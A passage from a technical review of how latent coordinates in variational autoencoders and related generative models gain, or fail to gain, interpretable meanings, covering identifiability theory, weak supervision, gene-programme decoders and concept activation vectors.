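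In their example, a linear decoder turns the latent vector $(x, y)$ into $(4x+y,\; -3x+y,\; 5x-y)$. Noise with standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ adds $50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2$ to the average squared error, where 50 is $4^2+3^2+5^2$. For coordinates in use, the KL penalty depends on the noise almost entirely through $-\log\sigma_x-\log\sigma_y$, so a given penalty fixes the product $s = \sigma_x\sigma_y$. To minimize the added error for a given $s$, $x$ must get less noise than $y$, because $x$ affects the output more. The minimum is $2\sqrt{50 \cdot 3}\,s \approx 24.5s$.

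If we rotate the latent space by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, the outputs without noise stay the same. With noise, the coefficients 50 and 3 become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error rises to $52.4s$. The best rotation gives an error of about $23.2s$, and in that rotation the two coordinates move the output in perpendicular directions.

Principal component analysis (PCA) also describes data along perpendicular directions, ordered by variance. Rolínek and colleagues proved that noise has a similar but local effect in neural decoders. Near each encoded point, different coordinates tend to change the output in perpendicular directions. To test this explanation, they let the noise be correlated between coordinates, which restores the symmetry. On dSprites, a score similar to MIG fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder, which has no noise.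 In a comparable test in 2026, Simon and colleagues replaced the encoder's separate bell curves with a more flexible distribution. The average DCI over ten runs fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes. The mechanism is therefore real, although even the higher dSprites scores are far from 1.

Perpendicular directions need not match anything a person would name. Color is a favorable case, because removing the correlations between colors in natural images yields one brightness axis and two "opponent" axes, red–green and blue–yellow, that resemble those of human vision. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, trained VAEs with three latent channels, each a coordinate repeated across a coarse grid of image positions. One channel controlled brightness and the other two the opponent colors. But a plain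 autoencoder learned closely similar axes, so encoder noise cannot be the only cause.

In the larger VAEs inside image generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2, individual channels had less distinct meanings. Most channels shifted the image along a mixture of colors, and two different channels could both turn it green. Large shifts also altered edges and textures. These models use a KL weight of about one millionth because their designers wanted accurate reconstructions rather than readable coordinates.

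### When perpendicular effects are enough

Simon and colleagues give the strongest theoretical case for learning without labels. They prove that the factors are identifiable, up to reordering and a separate rescaling of each, under two main conditions:

1. At every point, each factor changes the data in a direction perpendicular to the effects of the others. A further technical condition restricts how these directions vary across the latent space.
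2. Every combination of factor values can occur. For a ball on a rectangular field, any horizontal position can occur with any vertical one. Distance and angle from the centre fail the test, because the largest distances occur only towards the corners.

The result allows the factors to be correlated. It is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the theorem's entangled alternatives generally violate the first condition. In a test of 720 normalising flows on artificial data, ordinary flows fit the data but did not recover the factors, while flows trained with a penalty for non-perpendicular effects often recovered them almost perfectly.

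The artificial data met both conditions by construction, but real factors may not. Smiling and ageing, for example, both deepen the lines beside the mouth, so their effects on a photograph overlap. A model that enforces perpendicular effects would have to describe faces using other factors. Simon and colleagues treat perpendicular influence as part of what makes something a concept, but the concepts a doctor or an engineer uses need not meet this requirement. Other proposals make different assumptions. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025), for instance, looks for sudden jumps in the density of the factors and aligns the axes with them.

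### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested how well the penalties work. They trained six methods, including all of those above, on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each combination. The seed determines the random parts of training, such as the initial weights. Every model had ten latent coordinates and the same network architecture.

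The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A good seed often made up for a poor setting, enough to outscore a run with a better setting and a bad seed. An analyst who trains a single model therefore can't infer much about its coordinates from the method used.

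An obvious response is to train many models and keep the best, but the scores that identify the best need labels. Locatello and colleagues tried quantities that anyone can compute, such as the reconstruction error and the KL penalty, and found no consistent relationship with disentanglement. They also tried choosing settings on one dataset and using them on another. The table shows how often the chosen setting, with a new seed, did at least as well as a randomly selected model:

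| | Same dataset | Randomly chosen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Randomly chosen score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The right-hand column applies to someone with unlabelled data. The bottom figure is barely better than a coin toss and concerns only the choice of setting. The procedure does not identify which random seeds happen to give good results on the new data.

The penalties generally control the sampled coordinates, but analysts normally use the encoder's means, because the means do not change each time the encoder runs. As the penalties grew stronger in the experiments, total correlation generally fell between the sampled coordinates but generally rose between the means. The exception was the first version of DIP-VAE, which penalises the covariances of the means directly.

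These were small models from 2019, but results still vary across seeds. When Simon and colleagues repeated the standard β-VAE experiment on 3DShapes for their 2026 paper, the DCI averaged 0.53 across ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

### Coordinates that carry no information

A heavier KL penalty can also stop the model from using a coordinate at all. In posterior collapse, the encoder returns almost exactly the standard bell curve for that coordinate whatever the input, and the decoder ignores it. *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) counts a coordinate as active if the variance of its mean across the data exceeds 0.01. The threshold of 0.1 nats in the electrocardiogram study served a similar purpose.

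The simplest cause of collapse is that using the coordinate increases the KL penalty more than it reduces the reconstruction error. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives that complete collapse occurs when the variance of the decoder's noise exceeds the variance of the data along its largest principal direction. Kalinin's *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences* (2026) includes the weight β. In its linear model, a factor disappears if the variance it contributes is below β times the noise variance. Suppose three factors contribute variances of 4, 1 and 0.2, and the noise variance is 0.5. With β = 1, the model keeps the first two. With β = 4, the threshold rises to 2 and the model drops the second factor as well, even if that is the one a doctor cares about.

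Powerful decoders also cause collapse, because a decoder that predicts each pixel from the previous ones can model images well without using $z$. Common remedies include raising the KL weight gradually during training, updating the encoder more often than the decoder, and setting a minimum for the KL term. Tu and colleagues instead encode each reconstruction again and penalise the distance between the two latent vectors. They warn that the latent spaces of models with similar losses, and even similar mutual information, can be organised quite differently, so keeping a coordinate active does not give it a single meaning.

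Partial collapse can be harmless, as when the data have five factors and five of the model's ten coordinates collapse. A dictionary should mark those five as unused, because traversing one doesn't change the picture and all four attribution formulas give it zero credit for any output computed through the decoder.

### Strong influence is not clean meaning

Roy and colleagues examined how the size of coordinates' effects relates to how easy the coordinates are to interpret. They trained six types of model on five datasets with three seeds each, for 90 runs in all. They measured effect size with causal effect strength, which applies the replacement method to the whole decoded output and averages the squared change over the data. They then averaged over coordinates to get a figure for each model.

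Model types with stronger effects had lower DCI scores, with a correlation of −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3DShapes. On dSprites, for example, the plain VAE had an average effect of 8.2 and a DCI of 0.10, while a β-VAE with β = 4 had an effect of 5.0 and a DCI of 0.31. In a separate series of single runs, raising β from 1 to 16 reduced the effect from 8.1 to 3.1 and raised the DCI from 0.09 to 0.57, though not steadily.

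The evidence for a general trade-off is weak. The correlation was +0.18 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and +0.49 on SmallNORB, a collection of toy photographs, and neither was statistically significant. On the fifth dataset, MPI3D, collapsed coordinates produced infinite DCI values, so Roy and colleagues could not compute a correlation. In their conclusion, they nevertheless describe the trade-off as present in every dataset.

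Even the two strong correlations rest on very few points, because each type of model contributes only one average. The dSprites correlation uses five points. The 3DShapes correlation can be reproduced from the published averages only by leaving out DIP-VAE, which had an infinite score in one run. The team also ran β-TCVAE with a weight of 1 on all three parts of the KL penalty, which makes its objective the same as a plain VAE's.

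The results show that coordinates can be influential without each having a single meaning, and that one property can even increase as the other decreases. The coordinate that receives the most credit in an attribution may therefore mix several meanings. However, the experiment compares whole models, so it does not establish that the most influential coordinate within a given model is the most mixed.

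The heavier penalty also lowered some scores. With β = 4, the DCI fell from 0.10 to 0.09 on CelebA and from 0.27 to 0.22 on SmallNORB, and the MIG fell from 0.09 to 0.05 on MPI3D. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the β-VAE suppressing some of its ten coordinates, which leaves too few when the data have seven or more factors. This explanation fits MPI3D, where two of the ten fell below their threshold for a measurable effect, but not SmallNORB, which has only five factors, the same number as dSprites. They suggest that SmallNORB's small size may be the cause.

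### Aligned axes that still mix factors

Kalinin points out that a latent space can be well aligned with its axes, in the sense that Rolínek and colleagues described, while each axis still combines several physical factors. He studies a simplified VAE in which the data fall into classes, such as crystal structures in microscope images, and each class occupies its own region of the latent space. Independent encoder noise makes the loss higher for a boundary at 45 degrees to the axes than for one parallel to an axis. With two coordinates, the extra loss approaches $\tfrac12\log 2$, or 0.35 nats, when the classes are well separated.

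But the loss does not require a separate axis for the class. If the images also vary continuously, for example in shear, the model can reach a lower loss by placing the classes one after another along the coordinate that already encodes shear than by using a new coordinate. The axes are then aligned and the coordinates have locally perpendicular effects, yet one coordinate represents both class and shear.

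When there are more factors than coordinates, the model may drop the weakest factor, mix it with another, or fold it into a coordinate that is already in use. In a folded representation, the path through the latent space runs back and forth in stretches. One factor varies along each stretch, and the other changes from one stretch to the next. Kalinin measures the strength $A$ of the added factor as the variance it contributes to the data divided by $2\beta$ times the noise variance, and finds that the best number of stretches is roughly $\sqrt{2A}$. Direct optimisation of the simplified model gave 3, 4 and 6 stretches for strengths of 4, 8 and 16.

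Trained networks seldom fold so neatly. When he trained two-coordinate VAEs on data with three independent synthetic factors, they usually suppressed the third factor or mixed it with the other two. He also trained a two-coordinate VAE on rotated images of the digits 0, 1, 3 and 8. The digits formed nested rings, with 0 near the centre and 1 on the outside. The distance from the centre indicated the digit and the position around the ring indicated its orientation, so neither coordinate had a meaning of its own. Adding coordinates makes a cleaner layout possible but does not ensure it. For three classes that share one continuous factor, a third coordinate allowed a disentangled layout, but a folded one still had a lower loss.

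### Ordering the axes by variance

*PCA-VAE* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) puts a PCA layer between the encoder and the decoder, rather than relying on a VAE to approximate PCA by accident. The layer finds perpendicular directions in the encoder's output, sorts them by variance and updates them during training. Despite its name, the model is not a VAE in the usual sense, because it has no random sampling or KL penalty and trains on squared reconstruction error alone.

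Lu and colleagues claim that the resulting axes are ordered and interpretable. They varied each of the first five components in turn for one photograph of a face not used in training. The changes looked like background brightness, head pose, masculine or feminine facial structure, shading and amount of hair. This is suggestive, but it is only one face, and they report no disentanglement scores or comparisons between training runs. Some components in the supplement mix attributes. The eighth changes both expression and apparent gender, and the tenth links sunglasses with masculine features. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that complete disentanglement "is not guaranteed".

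The order is also less firmly fixed than in ordinary PCA, because the encoder sets the scales of the features, whereas PCA works on measurements whose scales are given. Suppose the encoder outputs two uncorrelated features, pose with variance 4 and lighting with variance 1, so pose comes first. An encoder that triples the lighting feature gives it a variance of 9 and puts it first, and a decoder that divides by three produces the same images. The encoder could also combine pose and lighting before stretching the result, which would make the principal directions themselves mixtures. All these models can have the same reconstruction error, so the order describes one trained encoder rather than the faces. *From Core to Detail* (2026) addresses part of this problem in normalising flows by keeping a standard Gaussian prior, which fixes the scale, and sorting perpendicular coordinates by importance.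 It enforces perpendicularity only as a soft constraint, because a strict one would make the model less accurate.

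## What do labels, known structure or interventions add?

Analysts usually know things about their data that the measurements don't contain, such as which hospital made a recording, which two video frames are neighbours, or which genes biologists group together. This information can make latent coordinates unique. Some of it can also be used to name them, but that kind is harder to collect, and its errors carry over into the dictionary.

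### A second observed variable

The identifiable VAE needs one extra observation $u$ for every item. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on $u$ and treats the coordinates as independent for each value of $u$:

$$p(z|u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big]$$

The fixed functions $Q_i$ and $T_{ij}$ set the type of distribution, the parameters $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ change with $u$, and $Z_i(u)$ normalizes the distribution. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both depend on $u$, the functions $T_{ij}$ are $z_i$ and $z_i^2$, so $k = 2$. Training works as in an ordinary VAE, except that the encoder also receives $u$ and the KL penalty measures the divergence from $p(z|u)$.

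The extra variable helps because an alternative set of coordinates must fit the data for every value of $u$ with a single decoder. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0, and $u$ records which of three hospitals an item came from. If the variances of $(z_1, z_2)$ are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the latent points form a round cloud in each hospital, and a rotation changes none of the clouds. If the variances are (1, 1), (½, 1) and (1, ½), two of the clouds are oval. Tilting an oval makes its coordinates correlated, which the conditional prior does not allow, so only the order and sign of the axes remain undetermined.

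In general, the theorem requires a reference value $u_0$ and $nk$ other values of $u$ for which the differences $\lambda(u) - \lambda(u_0)$ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Here $\lambda(u)$ is the vector of all $nk$ numbers $\lambda_{ij}(u)$. In the example, $k = 1$ and $\lambda_i$ is −1 divided by twice the variance. The oval clouds give the differences (−½, 0) and (0, −½), which are independent, while the round clouds give two multiples of (1, 1), which are dependent.

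So $u$ must take at least $nk + 1$ values and must affect the coordinates in different ways. Ten coordinates with changing means and variances require 21 values, but a healthy-or-ill label has only two. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the coordinates may still be unique when $u$ takes fewer values.

The proof subtracts the log-density of the data at $u_0$ from the log-density at $u$, which cancels every term that does not depend on $u$, including the one for how the decoder stretches space. The remaining linear equations give $T(z) = A\,\tilde{T}(\tilde{z}) + c$ for any two models that fit the data equally well, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. This requires the decoder to give different outputs for different latent vectors. When $k \geq 2$ and the functions are smooth enough, a second theorem shows that $A$ cannot mix different coordinates, so the two models' latents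 can differ only by reordering and a separate transformation of each coordinate.

A Gaussian prior is an exception if $u$ shifts its mean but not its variance, because this does not fix the axes. The clouds move but stay equally round, so rotating all the centres together gives another model that fits just as well.

In a test on artificial time series with five sources and 40 segments, $u$ was the segment number. The recovered coordinates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources, which a plain VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover. The paper originally extended the theorem to discrete data, which would include the gene counts discussed below. The team withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof, although its experiments suggest that the result may hold.

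### Pairs that share some factors

Practitioners often cannot label their data, as Syrota and colleagues point out, but they may get related observations without extra work. Between neighbouring frames of a video, for example, a robot's arm may move while the lighting stays the same. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that such pairs can be enough to identify the factors, even if nobody records which ones changed.

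One model generates pairs of observations by drawing $d$ factors, keeping a random subset $S$ of them, redrawing the other $k$, and decoding both the original and the changed factors. Suppose that the factors are independent and continuous with the same distribution, that the decoder is smooth with a smooth inverse, and that $k$ is known and the same for every pair. With unlimited data, any model of this form that reproduces the distribution of pairs recovers the factors up to reordering and a separate transformation of each.

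The theorem also requires that, for each factor, two random draws of $S$ have some chance of sharing that factor and nothing else. If colour and lighting always change together, no combination of pairs isolates colour, and a coordinate can mix the two. Two subsets of size $d - k$ overlap in at least $d - 2k$ factors, so an overlap of exactly one is possible only if $k \geq (d-1)/2$. With five factors, at least two must change in every pair, so the theorem doesn't cover pairs that differ in only one factor, though these might seem the most informative.

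Locatello and colleagues concede that real data may violate the assumptions, and they use the proof to guide a practical algorithm. For each coordinate, the encoder returns one bell curve per image. The algorithm computes the KL divergence between each pair of curves and sets a cutoff halfway between the largest and smallest divergence. If the divergences are 0.1, 0.3, 2.5 and 4.0, the cutoff is 2.05, and the algorithm treats the first two coordinates as shared. It replaces each shared coordinate's two curves with their average before decoding, so only the other coordinates can carry differences between the images. The cutoff gives the right number of changed factors if the encoder is already disentangled, but no proof covers the general case.

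The team trained over 15,000 models on five datasets and reports that the pairs reliably produced disentangled representations. The team could also choose among models without using a label-based score. This is a large improvement on the earlier study of 12,000 models, where analysts had no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels.

Recording how the two items in a pair are related takes more work from the person collecting the data. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) develops a theory of what follows from labels for some of the factors, from pairs known to match in a factor, and from pairs ranked by a factor. Such records also begin to provide names for the factors, since someone had to decide that two pictures show "the same colour".

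### Interventions

Interventions, or deliberate changes by an experimenter, can supply either kind of information. Locatello and colleagues describe their pairs as the result of interventions on a random subset of the factors. For the identifiable VAE, $u$ can record which intervention an item received. In the example with the oval clouds, we can replace the three hospitals with an untreated group, a treatment that halves the variance of $z_1$ and another that halves the variance of $z_2$. For Gaussians with mean 0, an untreated group and one such treatment per coordinate are enough to meet the theorem's condition.

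Many treatments, however, mainly shift an average. For Gaussians, that is the exceptional case in which the axes can still rotate. One remedy is to assume that each treatment affects few coordinates. Suppose a drug moves the centre of the cloud from (0, 0) to (3, 0). In a model rotated by 45 degrees, the drug moves it to about (2.1, 2.1), changing two coordinates instead of one. A penalty on the number of changed coordinates therefore selects the unrotated model. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) combines this idea with the identifiable VAE to study individual cells.

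*scDRP*, a 2026 method for predicting how cells respond to perturbations such as drugs, divides the latent coordinates into two groups in advance. The prior's mean and variance depend on both the perturbation and the cell type for the first group, but only on the cell type for the second. This labels the first group as "affected by the perturbation" without identifying what each coordinate in it means.

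These methods belong to causal representation learning, which also looks for latent variables that influence one another, as when one group of genes activates another. Neither of the two theorems covers that case. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) criticises the identifiable VAE's prior for treating the coordinates as independent given $u$. If $u$ is a patient's age, for instance, the prior cannot represent the fact that taller patients of the same age tend to weigh more.

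### Training a coordinate to follow an attribute

An intervention may isolate $z_1$ without revealing what $z_1$ is. To supply a name, the analyst can measure a property of each item and train a chosen coordinate to follow it. An early example, *GLSR-VAE* (2017), adds a penalty that ties movement along fixed latent directions to changes in the attributes of the decoded item. *Attri-VAE* (2022) does something similar for medical images, with a loss that Pati and Lerch published in 2021. For an attribute $a$ and its assigned coordinate $z_d$, the loss compares every pair of items $i$ and $j$ in a training batch:

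$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\,\Big|\tanh\!\big(\delta\,(z_d^{(i)} - z_d^{(j)})\big) - \operatorname{sgn}\!\big(a^{(i)} - a^{(j)}\big)\Big|$$

The first term maps the difference between the coordinates to a value between −1 and 1, and $\delta$ controls how sharply. The second term is 1 if item $i$ has more of the attribute and −1 if it has less. Suppose two hearts have volumes of 150 and 120 millilitres and $\delta = 1$. The error for the pair is 0.54 if their coordinates are 0.3 and −0.2, and 1.46 if the coordinates are swapped.

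Training therefore pushes the coordinate to rise with the volume. This fixes its sign but not its scale, so $z_d = 2$ does not correspond to a particular volume in millilitres. Information about volume can also appear in other coordinates. If larger patients have larger hearts, $z_d$ may partly encode body size, because the loss enforces only the order of the values. *GLSR-VAE* reports little correlation between its regularised and remaining dimensions, but uncorrelated coordinates can still share information.

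### Concept bottlenecks

In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) place a layer of human-chosen concepts, such as "smiling", inside the generator. The first part of the network feeds this layer, and the last part draws the image from its output. In addition to the usual generative loss, a concept loss trains the layer to predict the labels, and an orthogonality loss discourages overlap between the named concepts and the remaining information. The team built such layers into VAEs, diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (generators trained against a second network that learns to detect fakes).

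The model still needs some unnamed coordinates, because a short list of concepts cannot describe a whole photograph. Information about the named concepts can leak into these unnamed coordinates, so a concept may also affect the image through coordinates other than its own.

The 2024 design requires labelled photographs and trains the generator from scratch. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, instead insert a small autoencoder into a trained generator whose weights stay fixed. Its encoder converts the generator's internal vector into concept scores plus 40 unnamed numbers, and its decoder converts them back. The labels come from another model, so that model's mistakes carry over to the named scores. It can be CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text and so needs only the concepts' names.

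During training, the algorithm also swaps the scores for "smiling" and "not smiling", generates the new image, and checks whether the labelling model assigns it the intended concept. The unnamed numbers stay the same during this edit, which makes the network less likely to store the concept in them.

The new design predicted concepts with 86.6% accuracy, but its edits succeeded only 47.3% of the time, compared with 25.6% for the 2024 design. So even in the better system, an attribution to "smiling" usually refers to a concept that is in the picture, but changing that coordinate fails to change the concept in about half of the attempts. Training the new design took 14 GPU-hours rather than 50 for one generator, and 29.5 rather than 240 for a diffusion model.

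Researchers can use word embeddings, vectors that a language model assigns to words so that related words lie close together, to name latent coordinates without fixing a list of names in advance. In one design from 2021, images and words share a space, and a VAE must reconstruct each image's position in it through a linear layer with one column per latent coordinate. Each column is a vector in that space, so the words nearest to it suggest a name for the coordinate, but there are no labels to check the name against.

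### A decoder wired to gene programmes

Cell biology has the most developed vocabulary for naming latent coordinates. Single-cell sequencing counts the RNA copies of thousands of genes in each cell, and databases such as Reactome list the genes involved in each known process, called a gene programme. *Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases* (Lotfollahi, Rybakov et al., 2023) introduced expiMap, a VAE with one latent coordinate for each programme.

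The encoder is an ordinary neural network, and the names enter through the decoder. The team writes the database as a table $B$, where $B_{ij} = 1$ if gene $i$ belongs to programme $j$ and 0 otherwise. The decoder computes a score for each gene,

$$H_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, z_j + \text{a term for the study the cell came from},$$

and turns the scores into expected counts by exponentiating them, rescaling them to add up to 1, and multiplying by the total count for the cell. In the strict version of the model, $W_{ij}$ stays at zero wherever $B_{ij} = 0$. With two programmes and some invented weights, the decoder might look like this:

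| Gene | Interferon programme | B-cell programme |
|---|---|---|
| ISG15 | 0.4 | 0 |
| IFIT3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| CD79A | 0 | 0.9 |

If a cell's interferon coordinate is 2, its credit for the score of ISG15 is $0.4 \times 2 = +0.8$. All four attribution formulas give this value with a baseline of zero, because the score is linear. Before rescaling, this credit multiplies the gene's expression by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2. A biologist can now read "$z_7$ contributed +0.8" as "the interferon programme more than doubled ISG15 in this cell, relative to the baseline", and can look up the other genes in the programme. This describes a pattern of expression and is not proof that interferon reached the cell. Rescaling also slightly lowers the expected count of CD79A when ISG15 takes a larger share of the total, although CD79A's score does not depend on the interferon coordinate.

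The mask also limits rotation. Rotating two coordinates mixes their columns of weights, which would connect each programme's coordinate to the other programme's genes. The strict mask prevents this unless the two programmes have identical gene lists. A coordinate's sign can still flip if weights can be negative. Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity*, avoid this in a similar model by requiring every weight to be zero or positive, so a higher coordinate always means more expression of the programme's genes.

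Because databases are incomplete, expiMap also has a soft version. It lets a gene join a programme that does not list it, but adds a penalty proportional to $|W_{ij}|$, so the gene joins only if it improves the reconstruction enough. A separate penalty on each whole column switches off unneeded programmes.

### Checks on the gene-programme models

Lotfollahi and colleagues trained expiMap on 32,484 healthy immune cells from four studies, then added 13,576 blood cells from eight people with lupus. Some of these cells had been treated with interferon-β, a signalling protein that triggers antiviral defences. The programmes that differed most between treated and untreated cells included the interferon programmes, which rose in every cell type. Others, including one that contains the gene CXCL10, rose only in myeloid cells, a family that includes monocytes. The interferon result is reassuring,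 but it was an easy test because the database lists genes already known to respond to interferon.

In a harder test, the team removed the interferon programmes, two B-cell programmes and all the B cells from the first stage of training. They then added four new coordinates along with the lupus data, one tied to the B-cell receptor programme and three free to use any gene. The tied coordinate separated B cells from the rest. One free coordinate separated treated from untreated cells, and another distinguished the myeloid cells. The first of these free coordinates had therefore captured the missing interferon response, but it had no label, so the team identified it by comparing its 50 most influential genes with existing gene lists. They acknowledge that validating such coordinates takes expert knowledge.

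Genes outside the mask can provide a more independent check. Seninge and colleagues found that VEGA's cell-division coordinate accounted for 64% of the variance in the expression of MKI67, a standard marker of dividing cells that is not in the programme's gene list. This supports the label "cell division", although coordinates for related programmes might also correlate with MKI67.

In 2025, *A systematic characterization of fibroblast subtypes and heterogeneity* used VEGA to score 157,984 connective-tissue cells on 50 programmes such as hypoxia and glycolysis. A more conventional gene-set score also showed strong differences between subtypes, but both methods used the same 50 gene lists, so an error in a list would affect both. *Quantitative characterization of cell niches in spatially resolved omics data*, also from 2025, extends the approach to data that include each cell's position in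 a tissue, and again adds new programmes for patterns not covered by existing knowledge.

### When the label and the coordinate disagree

If a model with a fixed vocabulary has only named coordinates, it has to represent unlisted patterns through them, which distorts what they encode. Free coordinates can capture these patterns instead, but too many can take over what the named ones should encode, and Seninge and colleagues recommend no more than 16. Enlarging the vocabulary can also make the scores less stable. In *NetActivity enhances transcriptional signals by combining gene expression*, an autoencoder's scores hardly depended on the random starting weights when it used 1,518 selected gene sets, but they were less stable when it used every available set from the same two databases.

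Overlapping programmes make a low score hard to interpret. A standard VAE prior discourages correlated coordinates, so if two programmes have nearly the same gene list, the model may arbitrarily use one and neglect the other. VEGA counters this by randomly disabling coordinates during training, which encourages the model to keep both. In expiMap, the column penalty switches redundant programmes off. A programme with no score may therefore still be active in the cell, with its activity assigned to an overlapping programme.

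VEGA's fixed connections cannot correct a wrong or incomplete gene list, as its developers acknowledge. The soft mask can, but every correction moves the coordinate away from the list it is named after. In the B-cell test, 84 genes were active in the wired coordinate, and 66 of them came from the original list. Nine of the other 18 were known B-cell markers, so the change looks like an improvement in this case.

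Even a fixed mask does not ensure that a coordinate represents what its label names. *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* (2026) examined a network that predicts how plant buds grow, and compared its named internal nodes with the true levels of the substances they are named after. On 20,000 held-out test lines, the correlations were 0.93 for sucrose, 0.88 for the hormone auxin and 0.87 for cytokinins, but only 0.15 for strigolactones. An attribution to the "strigolactones" node would therefore almost certainly have been misleading. This network had received no measurements of these substances during training. Training the nodes partly on such measurements made all the correlations strong.

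Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, tested whether the annotations contribute anything. They retrained 15 published networks wired to biological programmes, replacing the wiring with random connections of the same density, and ran every version 20 times. The random versions predicted at least as well in all 15 cases and significantly better in three. They also picked out known disease genes about as often. In a cancer model, 21 of the 100 most important features were known tumour-related features with the real programmes, compared with 20 with the random ones. The importance rankings agreed only partly, with rank correlations of 0.4 and 0.56 between the real and random versions of two other models.

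These networks predict outcomes such as survival or disease type, so the result does not transfer directly to VAE decoders. It also concerns accuracy and input features more than the named nodes. But it shows that good predictions and plausible genes are not evidence for a node's label. The same control would suit VEGA and expiMap. If a coordinate wired to random genes separated treated from untreated cells as well as the interferon coordinate does, the separation would not be evidence for the interferon label.

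Importance scores for named nodes need controls as well. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* reports that networks with the same design, trained on the same data, gave different interpretations depending on their random starting weights. The team also trained networks on shuffled labels and on artificial inputs, and found that some nodes scored highly because of their position in the network. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a critical review, adds that small samples, which are common in medicine, make the instability from starting weights worse.

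## How do people build a dictionary for a model that is already trained?

An analyst can search a trained model's latent space for directions that match human concepts, without changing the model. People supply the meaning by labelling examples, choosing pairs of images or describing what they see.

Fitting directions to labels also avoids the rotation problem. If a second training run produces a rotated copy of the same latent space, a direction $u$ fitted to the same labelled images rotates with it. The credit $(u \cdot z)(u \cdot \nabla h)$ stays the same because rotation preserves both dot products. But finding the right $u$ is difficult when labels tend to occur together.

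### Directions from labelled examples

The simplest method is to train a classifier on latent vectors. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) did this for a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns 512 latent numbers into a realistic face. They generated 500,000 faces from random latent vectors and used a separate network to score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they selected the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, and trained a linear classifier on 70% of these to predict a face's group from its latent vector alone.

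A linear classifier divides the latent space with a flat boundary. Let $n$ be the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the side with the attribute. This vector, called the normal, is the dictionary entry. The product $n \cdot z$ measures how far a face lies on the positive side, and the user edits the face by moving along $n$:

$$z_{\text{edit}} = z + \alpha n$$

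On held-out faces with clear attributes, the classifiers were at least 95.6% accurate. On 480,000 unselected faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. Small edits worked well, but after large ones the face no longer looked like the same person.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues had already used the same construction inside image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The user collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, along with random photographs, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v$, is the normal to the classifier's decision boundary. The concept need not have been a label in the network's training, and in one case 30 photographs per concept were enough.

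If $h$ is the network's score for a class such as "zebra", its sensitivity to stripes for a given image is

$$S = v \cdot \nabla h$$

This is the second factor in the credit formula. It measures how fast the score would change if the image became slightly more striped, not how striped the image already is. Kim and colleagues summarise a class by the TCAV score, the share of its images for which $S$ is positive. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.8, even if all 80 sensitivities are tiny. *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that counting only the signs can give the TCAV score a large variance.

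Any set of images, even a random one, produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore refit each CAV, typically 500 times, against different random photographs, and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) traces the variation between refitted CAVs to both the choice of random images and the randomness in training the classifier. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that CAVs can also be inconsistent between layers and can depend on where the concept appears in the image.

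Kim and colleagues also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The TCAV scores showed that its grade 1 predictions were sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. A doctor who saw this wanted the network to give that aneurysm less weight for grade 1. She could ask for this because the direction had a medical name, but the team did not make the change.

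### When the best classifier points the wrong way

A direction that detects a concept well may be a poor direction for editing it. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to a latent vector. An unrelated disturbance with variance 1 shifts both coordinates by the same amount, and each coordinate also has independent noise with variance 1. The best linear classifier weights the coordinates in the ratio 2 to −1, because subtracting some of the second coordinate cancels part of the disturbance. Its weight vector is about 27 degrees from the concept's true direction. Moving a latent vector along it would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept does not affect.

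Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, recommend a different formula. For yes-or-no labels, it amounts to the difference between the average vectors of the two groups:

$$v = \bar{z}_{\text{with}} - \bar{z}_{\text{without}}$$

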